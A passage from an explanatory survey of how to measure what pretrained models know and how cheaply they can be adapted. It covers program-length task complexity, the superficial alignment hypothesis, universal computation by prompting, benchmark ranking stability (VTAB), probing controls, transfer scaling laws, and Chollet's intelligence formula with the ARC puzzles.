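The first two kinds use the model to compress their text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, arithmetic coding stores it in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length.

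Training data can take fewer bits to store than the parameters that training produces. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical models, the same list of questions and an agreed training procedure. Alice sends Bob only the answers. Bob trains his copy on them and ends up with exactly the same model as Alice, even if training changed billions of parameters.

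Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this point against an argument by earlier researchers, who had compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits, while the mathematics dataset in these experiments takes only 30 million bits.

Even the compressed data can overstate what a model learns. Suppose that the answers to 1,000 questions are coin flips. Alice has to send about 1,000 bits, but Bob's model gets no better at predicting new flips. Donoway and colleagues correct for this with a quantity they call excess description length:

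excess = bits needed to send n answers during training − n × bits per new answer after training.

For the coin flips, the excess is about 1,000 − 1,000 × 1 = 0. If the answers had followed a learnable rule, the second term would be smaller and the excess would be positive. Program length is measured without subtracting a term like this.

### What a few hundred bytes can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They started from each model's checkpoint after the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether replies obey simple rules such as using no commas.

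Before adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one ImageNet photograph, brought it to 78.4%, and longer programs did not improve much on that. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with reference translations. The models needed longer programs for IFEval, where they reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

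Ordinary code makes up much of the shortest programs. The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, depending on the method, so at least 2,080 of the 4,358 bits have nothing to do with mathematics. That leaves fewer than 300 bytes for information about the task. As with Qwen's 13 parameters, the model probably had the skill already, and the examples made it work through each problem and give its answer in the expected form.

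Prompt programs generally did best at the shortest lengths, data programs at medium lengths and adapter programs at the longest. This order may partly reflect which adapters were tested. A program containing the 13-parameter TinyLoRA update could be among the shortest. Counting 16 bits per parameter may also overstate the length of adapter programs. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much random text an adapter can store and found 2.00 bits per parameter for one model, although the adapter's true capacity may be higher.

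### Pretraining and post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before pretraining, after pretraining and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. With random parameters, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long the program. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%. On IFEval, pretraining raised the best score from 26.6% to 68.5%. The untrained network probably reached 26.6% because even a meaningless reply can follow some of the rules, such as avoiding commas.

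Pretraining made these scores possible, but reaching them could still take a long program. On GSM8K, the pretrained SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all the model's parameters. Olmo 3 7B needed 5 million bits for its best GSM8K score and 25 million for its best IFEval score. After post-training, neither model improved much with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The best scores also rose, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

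However, the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop in program length. They also plotted the curves for translation and for a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they base their main conclusions on GSM8K and IFEval.

This measure counts information about a task if it is in the program, but not if it is in the model. Post-training used about 150 gigabytes of data for SmolLM3 and 180 for Olmo 3, and some of that data supplied information that a longer program would otherwise have to contain. A developer could make any model look general by training it on the tasks in the test collection. As with Qwen's results in mathematics, the short programs that the post-trained models need are weak evidence about unrelated tasks.

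### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The study's title refers to the superficial alignment hypothesis from LIMA, a 2023 paper that used 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained language model into a capable assistant. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it how to format its answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate this as the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program can reach high performance if it has access to a pretrained model. They found no principled way to define "short" or "high", so they report the whole curve of performance against program length.

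*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) is one of several critiques of the original hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning continued to improve, and accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples. They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the other solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time.

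Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that how long the program must be depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes may be enough to reach 72%, while gaining the last few points takes far more information. This makes the two sets of results compatible, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its supporters can always choose a lower target or allow a longer program.

In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that post-training mostly brings out what is already in the pretrained model, but he objects to the word "superficial". Training a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead it to write long chains of reasoning and do better on other reasoning tests, which is more than a change of style. His disagreement with Vergara-Browne and colleagues seems small, since a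 short program can greatly change what a model does.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as whatever a pretrained model can gain from changing only its output layer. They trained the output layers of two Llama 2 models to imitate the chat versions. This removed unsafe and toxic replies as completely as full post-training did, but achieved only 58% of its improvement on GSM8K. In one example, the altered model set out a problem about pastries correctly, then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. They conclude that post-training also improves reasoning.

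Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same restriction on Olmo 3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when the output layer can use it. This is a fair reply if the question is how much information adaptation adds, but it doesn't answer Chen and colleagues' question of where in the network the change has to happen.

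A better score also doesn't show whether training brought out an ability or created it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that knowing the training method doesn't resolve this, since supervised training and reinforcement learning might each do either. Measuring the program's length in bits makes the question a matter of degree, because the length limits how much of the ability the program can contain, which is not much for a 500-byte program but might be nearly all of it for a 6-gigabyte one.

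### Costs that don't add to the length

No algorithm can calculate task complexity in general, so the measured lengths are upper bounds, like the other measures of adaptation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining training examples with a few adjustable parameters, but this did not produce better programs. They note that their existing programs might be close to the shortest possible, or that this combination might be a poor one.

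The length of the program, like a count of changed parameters, doesn't include the work of finding the adaptation. An adapter for GSM8K is trained on 395,000 examples, but only the adapter's parameters count toward the length. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues had a stronger model write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts. They kept the correct answers and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples. Every adapter trained on those examples benefits from this work, but the work adds no bits to the adapter's length.

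In principle, a short adaptation program can take an enormous amount of search to find. Suppose a developer trains a model to perform some task only when the prompt contains a secret password of 128 random bits. The program that unlocks the task is just those 128 bits plus a short script, so anyone who knows the password can use the ability immediately. Guessing the password would take more than 10³⁸ attempts on average.

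The length of a program also doesn't include the computation needed to run it. A data program fine-tunes the model on up to hundreds of thousands of examples before it answers anything. Two programs of the same length can therefore require very different amounts of computation.

Python libraries also don't count toward the program's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that someone could abuse this rule by moving an entire program into a library, and say that they didn't. In theory, the choice of programming language matters little, because switching languages changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one language run on the other. But the libraries that load and run language models contain far more than 4,358 bits of code, so this fixed number could be much larger than the program lengths being measured. Comparing models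 on the same system is therefore safer than relying on the absolute length of a very short program.

### Why a blank computer looks adaptable

A computer with no software can run any program, so people can adapt it to any task a computer can do. This adaptability is not evidence that the blank computer contains any knowledge of those tasks. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, because several results show that prompts can turn them into general-purpose computers.

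Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program of simple instructions, such as moving along a tape or writing a zero. The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output. They designed this transformer for the purpose, but Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, obtained a similar result with an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found a single prompt that makes the model correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a system that can simulate any computer if its text can grow without limit.

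Training isn't necessary either. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested random networks on a system with 1,857 rules. At each step, the system reads two symbols, appends one or two to the text and moves forward by one. They kept each network's parameters fixed and trained a codebook, a pair of other networks that translate the symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, random networks of several designs applied every rule correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but doesn't increase what it can compute. The random network holds no information about the rules, so that information must come from the codebook.

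Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, give an example in which it is easy to see where the information comes from. Their transformer has one attention layer with random parameters, and its prompt consists of n tokens whose numerical values people can choose freely. Each token encodes an example input xᵢ and its output yᵢ. For a new input x, the network approximately computes

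(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²).

This is a weighted average of the example outputs. The examples closest to x count the most, and h controls how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. With enough examples, the average can approximate any function in a broad class, but all of the network's information about the function is in the prompt.

The prompt can also become very long. For functions whose rate of change has a fixed limit, the bound on the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+k)), where n is the prompt's length in tokens and k is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Halving the bound on the squared error takes about 4 times as many tokens when k is 2, and 64 times as many when k is 10. A proof that a suitable prompt exists also doesn't mean that anyone could learn it in practice, as *On the Universality of Transformer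 Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out.

A universal model can run the shortest ordinary program for a task. The shortest prompt that adapts it to the task is therefore at most C(T, d) bits long, plus a fixed number of bits for translating the program into a prompt. This guarantees that the model can be adapted, but not that the prompt will be shorter than the program. A short prompt is evidence about the model only if the shortest program without the model is much longer.

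The information I(T, d; M) handles this correctly, because it is close to zero for a blank computer. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure it, since they would need the shortest program that works without any pretrained model. The post-trained SmolLM3 gives an upper limit on that program's length. Its 3 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 48 billion bits, and a program made of them and a small script scores 82.8% on GSM8K. The shortest program could be far shorter, because much of what SmolLM3 has learned is irrelevant to school mathematics. But it is hard to believe that 4,358 bits of ordinary code could solve 72% of the problems, so Olmo 3 32B almost certainly shortens the program a great deal, though nobody knows by how much.

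The random networks partly substitute for this missing figure, since they show how little the same methods achieve without pretraining. But they don't show how long a program would actually need to be without a model. A program as long as Olmo 3 7B's parameters could replace the random values with the pretrained ones, and a little further adaptation would then bring the network to 67.6%, not 1.1%. As with the image classifiers, the untrained baseline tests one way of adapting a network, and a better method could change the result.

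Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that I(T, d; M) could help assess the risk of publishing a model's parameters. If it is low for a dangerous task, publication doesn't make that task easier. The assessment would require estimating the program length needed without the model, which is harder to estimate than the length needed with it. It would also need to account for the difficulty of finding the program, because a short program does little harm until someone finds it, but then takes almost no effort to copy.

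## Scoring models on many tasks within a fixed budget

Program length measures the cost of adapting a model to one task. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, or VTAB, which Zhai and colleagues introduced for image models in 2019, instead gives every model the same number of labelled examples on many tasks. Ideally, these would cover everything a person can do just by looking at a picture. VTAB approximates this with 19 hand-picked tasks in three groups:

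- Seven natural tasks use ordinary photographs, for instance of flowers, pets or house numbers.
- Four specialised tasks use images from other equipment, such as satellites, microscopes and retina cameras.
- Eight structured tasks involve counting objects or estimating their position, angle or distance, mostly in computer-generated scenes.

Each task has 1,000 labelled examples, 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Every task is a classification task, so the same adaptation procedure works for all of them. The final score is the unweighted average of the 19 accuracies. Nobody may pretrain on the test tasks, even on their unlabelled images. This rule avoids the difficulty with the post-trained language models and their short programs.

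### What the 2019 comparison found

Zhai and colleagues compared 18 methods, using networks of similar design. All but the untrained baseline were pretrained on ImageNet, but on different tasks. Supervised networks learned to predict the labels. Self-supervised networks learned from tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Generative networks learned to produce or reconstruct images.

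The untrained baseline averaged 42.1%. The best self-supervised network, trained on rotations, reached 59.6%, and the supervised network reached 65.6%. A network trained on both labels and rotations scored highest, at 67.5%. Generative networks did worst overall, and those trained to compress and rebuild images scored below the untrained baseline.

They then searched much more thoroughly for good adaptation settings for four of the methods. Averaging their results within each group shows where pretraining helped:

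| Pretraining | Natural (%) | Specialised (%) | Structured (%) | All 19 tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Labels | 71.4 | 84.3 | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| Labels and rotations | 70.3 | 83.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| Labels and recognising altered copies of a picture | 71.7 | 84.9 | 67.5 | 72.7 |

Pretraining on ImageNet labels added 22 points on natural tasks but only 5 on structured ones. On one structured task, estimating the camera's elevation, the supervised network scored 57.8%, below the untrained baseline's 79.1%. So a network that adapts well to many kinds of photograph can still be a poor starting point for judging angles.

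The thorough search raised the untrained baseline by 17 points and the supervised network by less than 6, so the apparent benefit of pretraining fell from 23.5 points to 12.0. As in the GPT-2 experiments, weak tuning had distorted the comparison. Replacing fine-tuning with a linear probe lowered the supervised network's score from 65.6% to 57.3%. It also changed how some networks ranked. One generative network scored higher than two self-supervised ones when all three had probes, but lower than both after fine-tuning.

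These rankings are now mainly of historical interest, because they compare small networks pretrained on 1.28 million photographs. The ban on pretraining on test tasks is still valuable, and is one reason why Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) chose VTAB for their analysis in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They point out that benchmarks for foundation models don't guarantee that test tasks were kept out of pretraining. A model trained on a large part of the web may score well after 1,000 examples because it adapts easily, or because it had already seen the task. Fixed-budget scores are therefore most informative now for models whose training data are known.

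### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) scored 32 models on VTAB and checked whether parts of the benchmark rank them the same way as the whole. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when two rankings order half of all pairs of models the same way. The ranking on the structured tasks alone had a correlation of about 0.7 with the full ranking, so the two ordered about 85% of pairs the same way. For single tasks, the average correlation was about 0.60, and some correlations were negative. The best model also differed across VTAB's three groups of tasks.

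Part of the problem is that tasks can overlap. Two of the structured tasks use the same pictures of simple shapes, one to count them and the other to judge distance, so these pictures count twice in the average. Rankings on language benchmarks are no more stable. Dehghani and colleagues took the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set.

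The formula for combining scores seems to matter less. Zhai and colleagues tried seven alternatives to the plain average, and each had a correlation above 0.87 with it. But the choice of formula can still change the order of closely ranked models. Longjohn and colleagues examined the 16 models on the original VTAB leaderboard, where the top two averaged 68.0% and 67.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.1 to 0.8 points, so the data don't show which is better. When they rescaled each task by its highest and lowest observed scores, the order reversed, though the interval for that difference just reached zero.

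The network trained only on rotations ranked sixth in the plain average, but first when structured tasks had most of the weight. Someone who wants a model to judge distances would miss this strength if they saw only a single generality score.

These intervals probably understate the real uncertainty. Longjohn and colleagues didn't have the models' individual answers, so they simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. Their intervals account for the limited number of test pictures, but not for how much the scores would change with a different set of 1,000 training examples, another training run or a different set of 19 tasks.

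### Two curves that cross

A benchmark with one budget gives a single point on each model's curve of performance against cost. The loss-data curve of Whitney and colleagues plots L(n), a probe's expected loss on new cases, against n, the number of labelled examples it has learned from. Lower loss is better. Three older measures correspond to parts of this curve:

- Validation loss is L(n), the height of the curve at one dataset size. VTAB's accuracies are similar, since they also describe performance at one size.
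- Description length is L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n), the area under the curve up to one dataset size.
- Mutual information depends on the height of the curve as n grows without limit. It ignores cost, so an encrypted message counts as fully informative about the enemy's plan even if nobody can decode it.

To keep rankings from depending on n, Whitney and colleagues define two measures with a fixed target loss, ε (epsilon):

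epsilon sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = the sum, over all n, of L(n) − ε wherever this is positive.

Epsilon sample complexity measures how many examples adaptation takes. Surplus description length measures adaptation in bits, as the area between the loss curve and the target loss. It resembles the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, but subtracts a loss chosen in advance instead of the loss reached after training.

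Suppose that two models face a yes-or-no task on which guessing costs 1 bit per answer. With model A, the loss is 1 bit for the first 10 examples and 0.3 bits from the eleventh on. With model B, it is 1 bit for the first 100 examples and 0.1 bits after that. The measures then give these results:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss at 50 examples | 0.3 | 1 | A |
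| Loss at 200 examples | 0.3 | 0.1 | B |
| Description length at 200 examples (bits) | 67 | 110 | A |
| Description length at 1,000 examples (bits) | 307 | 190 | B |
| Sample complexity for a loss of 0.3 | 11 | 101 | A |
| Surplus description length for a loss of 0.3 (bits) | 7 | 70 | A |
| Sample complexity for a loss of 0.1 | Never reached | 101 | B |
| Surplus description length for a loss of 0.1 (bits) | Infinite | 90 | B |

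B has the lower loss after 100 examples, but description length favours A until there are 415, because it still includes B's slow start.

The curves also cross in real experiments. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to read MNIST digits from three kinds of input: the raw pixels, the activations of a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the output of a network that had learned to compress the digits themselves. With 60 labelled digits, the compressed version gave the lowest loss, 0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph network. With 31,936, it gave the highest, 0.13, against 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for the pixels. To reach a loss of 0.1, the probe needed 3,395 examples with the photograph network and 31,936 with the pixels. At 60 examples, none of the inputs had reached that loss, so the new measures could only give lower bounds, which are more useful than a ranking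 of three probes that all work badly.

### When the probe learns the task itself

The size of a probe is also a kind of budget, because a large probe can learn a task itself, and people might credit the model for the result. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this with ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. The control task, which Voita and Titov later reused, gives each word a random tag that the probe has to memorise. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

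| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe can memorise the random tags because ELMo's activations still reveal which word they came from, so the probe only has to map each word to its tag. More generally, if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 hardly affects accuracy on the real task but makes memorising much harder.

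Description length can measure this effort without a hand-picked probe size. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov calculated it in two ways. A variational code counts the bits needed to describe the probe, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. An online code encodes each batch of labels using a probe trained on the earlier batches, without describing the probe itself. Yogatama and colleagues also used an online code with BERT.

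On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The online code took 96 and 515. The agreement between the codes suggests that the same strong regularity in the activations allows a probe to be simple and to learn from few examples.

Control tasks can be hard to interpret, because low selectivity can mean either that the probe is powerful or that the model makes words easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses a learned prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the model can still help with random tags, because its activations identify the words.

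Researchers still use these controls, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. The best control depends on which shortcuts a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

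### Pretraining counted as extra data

Another way to measure the benefit of pretraining is to ask how much additional data an untrained network would need to catch up. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned language models on Python code and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. Effective data transferred, D_T, is the amount of extra Python that the second model would need to reach the same loss. When fine-tuning data are scarce, it roughly follows

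D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The constants depend on the pretraining data:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a 40-million-parameter model pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the formula gives about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues report a measured ratio of about 1,000 for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single model.

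Ten times as much fine-tuning data increases D_T only 1.5-fold, so the ratio of D_T to fine-tuning data falls from 475 to 72. Making the model ten times larger increases D_T 2.4-fold, roughly as much as using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data would.

Hernandez and colleagues think the exponents measure how general a model is and how close two kinds of data are, with a smaller α meaning closer data. However, β was the same for both pretraining mixtures, so it doesn't show whether a model has learned from more varied data, a difference that appears in k and α. They also used Python as the only target, and a measure of generality would need many targets.

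The text-trained models might have benefited from Python that was already in their web text. The larger ones performed as if their pretraining text had contained 0.3% Python. If that were the explanation, deliberately adding another 0.3% would have doubled the effective data, but it increased it 4.5-fold. Most of the benefit therefore came from the text rather than from any Python in it.

Pretraining can also hurt performance. When trained on plenty of Python code, small pretrained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 to 100 times as much data as a model of their size can normally use. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and acknowledge that better tuning might have prevented it.

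Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked at how far more pretraining can help. He fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on small amounts of five kinds of data and fitted the formula

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E.

Here p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. A, α and β are fitted constants, and α and β are different from the exponents in the previous formula. E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. G, the transfer gap, is what remains in the brackets after unlimited pretraining, so a large G means the task will always need a lot of fine-tuning data.

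The gap was 0.17 for mathematics papers, 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional universe. The genome's gap was smaller than that of the textbook, even though the textbook is in English. Barnett suggests that the genome has little structure to learn, since its irreducible loss was the highest of the five, at 2.68. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining helps a lot or that there is little for any model to learn.

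### Robots and chaotic systems

Researchers in other fields now compare models at several budgets. *Learning Transferable Predictability Representations* (Goswami and Ganguly, 2026) trained a network on data from 12 chaotic systems to rate short time series on a five-level scale from stable motion to pure noise. It then adapted the network, along with an untrained baseline, to five new systems using 5 to 100 labelled samples from each. The pretrained network did better on average at every budget. On one system, the baseline hadn't learned to order the levels even with 100 samples. This is good evidence that pretraining reduced the amount of labelled data needed for adaptation, though the new systems were mathematically similar to the old ones.

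All these methods require adapting the model before measuring the cost. Zhang and colleagues designed FlowEval to avoid this for robot models that turn random noise into a series of movements step by step. For a successful demonstration, the correct change is the difference between the noise and the demonstrated movements. FlowEval compares the size and direction of this change with those of the change the model predicts. The first step alone distinguishes tasks almost as well as the best step, so the test takes little computation.

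Zhang and colleagues found their correlation between this initial score and the value of extra demonstrations by fitting the equation

R = β₀ + β₁L + β₂m + β₃Lm,

where R is the success rate after fine-tuning, L is the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, and m is the FlowEval score before fine-tuning. L and m are measured from their averages. If β₃ isn't zero, the benefit of extra demonstrations depends on the initial score. It differed significantly from zero for two models that hadn't been pretrained on the simulated kitchen tasks. For one of them, the result covers only 50 and 150 demonstrations, because 29.4% of its training runs with 500 collapsed. Two related models that had already trained in the same environment showed no significant effect.

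The score is harder to interpret when the new robot encodes its movements differently from the robots in pretraining. The model's predictions can then be wrong partly because of the encoding, and a smaller initial error doesn't always mean more success after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work calibrated forecasts of how much data a target success rate requires, so finding out whether 50 demonstrations are enough still means fine-tuning the model and testing it.

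## Intelligence defined as efficient learning, and the ARC tests

Fixing the number of examples used to adapt a model doesn't account for what the model learned in pretraining. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a definition of intelligence that does. Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn it and can probably learn other things too, whereas a chess program may be unable to do anything else.

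Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. He measures this efficiency relative to the system's priors (the relevant information it starts with), its experience (the relevant information it receives while learning) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from the training).

### The formula, term by term

With some indices left out, the definition is

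intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)].

- ω (omega) is the value someone places on the task. It is zero for tasks outside the chosen range.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- C is a curriculum, meaning everything the learner meets in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the learner to θ, so a learner that often fails scores lower.
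- G is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the learner in its initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner's initial state already supplies.
- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the learner receives in training, divided by the length of the solution.

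The solution here is the shortest program that reaches θ, measured in bits, as in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' work on program length.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (G) with labelled points on a line. The training point at −0.75 is false and the one at 0.15 is true. The rule "true if positive" fits both and is very short. But if the test point at −0.1 is true, that rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the nearest label gets it right. When the shortest training solution also passes the test, G is zero, and solving the task adds nothing to the score.

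How much experience is counted depends on the learner as well as the lessons. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a 100-step course, only those ten count as its experience, whereas all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them to reach the same point.

Suppose two learners reach the required skill on a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, and G is 0.6 for both. To keep the sum simple, ω and θ are 1 and both learners always succeed. Learner A learns each fact the first time, so it needs 800 bits of experience. Learner B needs many repetitions, for a total of 1,800 bits of experience.

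A: 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6

B: 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.3

Their final skill is equal, but A is twice as intelligent by this measure. The formula leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, which Chollet mentions as possible additions.

### Pretraining as experience or as a prior

Applying the formula requires deciding when learning begins. If a language model starts learning when its parameters are still random, its pretraining counts as experience. If it starts when someone gives the pretrained model a new task, pretraining counts as part of its priors, much like what a newborn inherits from evolution. Chollet's text supports both readings.

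Chollet's view supports counting pretraining as experience, because he treats a neural network's training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product. Comparing a pretrained model to a newborn also looks weak on his account of what people are born with, which relies on the theory of Core Knowledge. That theory lists a few innate assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Evolution can pass on very little information, and other animals share most of these assumptions. A model trained on the web, by contrast, has absorbed much of what people spend years learning.

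One reason to count pretraining as a prior is that the formal definition takes the learner as it is when training on a task begins and ignores how it got there. Chollet also thinks a test shouldn't correct for assumptions about how to learn, because they are part of the intelligence it is meant to measure. The genome model Evo 2 seems to have gained an ability of this kind from pretraining. But Chollet does want tests to control for knowledge about the world, and he admits that the boundary between the two is blurred.

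An imaginary model illustrates the choice. Pretraining gave it 900 of the 1,000 bits in the task above, but with so much repetition that they count as 4,000 bits of experience. A few examples in a prompt supply the remaining 100 bits.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model, pretraining as experience | 0 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
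| Model, pretraining as a prior | 0.9 | 0.1 | At most 0.1 | At most 0.1 |

Pretraining still lowers the score when it is counted as a prior, because priors are in the denominator too. Counting it this way also lowers the difficulty, since a model that starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits has at most 100 left to work out. The model therefore scores far below learner A on both readings, though for different reasons. If it had learned each fact on first exposure, it would score 0.6 on the first reading, the same as learner A, but still at most 0.1 on the second. Pretraining data unrelated to the task have almost no effect on the score on either reading.

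The verdict reverses only if one ignores pretraining and counts what each learner needs afterward. The model then needs 100 bits and learner A needs 800. Chollet recommends this simpler comparison only for systems with similar priors, and says that systems with more extensive priors shouldn't take such a test. By that advice, a model trained on the web shouldn't be compared with people this way.

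Counting pretraining as experience seems right for judging a training method, because it includes everything the method used. Latent generality measures what people can do with a finished model, so the measurement has to start from that model.

### What the formula can't pin down

As with task complexity, nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that generalisation difficulty (G) depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose that in one language the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, so G is 0.01, nearly the lowest possible difficulty. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, G for the same task is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, which is nearly the highest.

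Fixing one simple language in advance would solve this problem, but not the first. Gurevich thinks the mathematics can still serve as inspiration. Chollet likewise offers his definition as a guide for research and for building tests, and doesn't claim it is the only valid one.

### Puzzles on coloured grids

Chollet published such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with the definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids in up to ten colours. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the whole output grid, including choosing its size. The solver has three attempts and gets no credit for a partly correct grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver has to complete a symmetrical pattern.

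The design follows the formula quite closely. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits experience, and the puzzles are meant to require only Core Knowledge, with no words or cultural symbols. Every puzzle has its own rule, and 200 of the original 1,000 were private, so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Chollet expected a typical person to solve most of the test puzzles without practice.

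The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. In its 2024 competition, systems that briefly trained themselves on each puzzle scored 53.5%.

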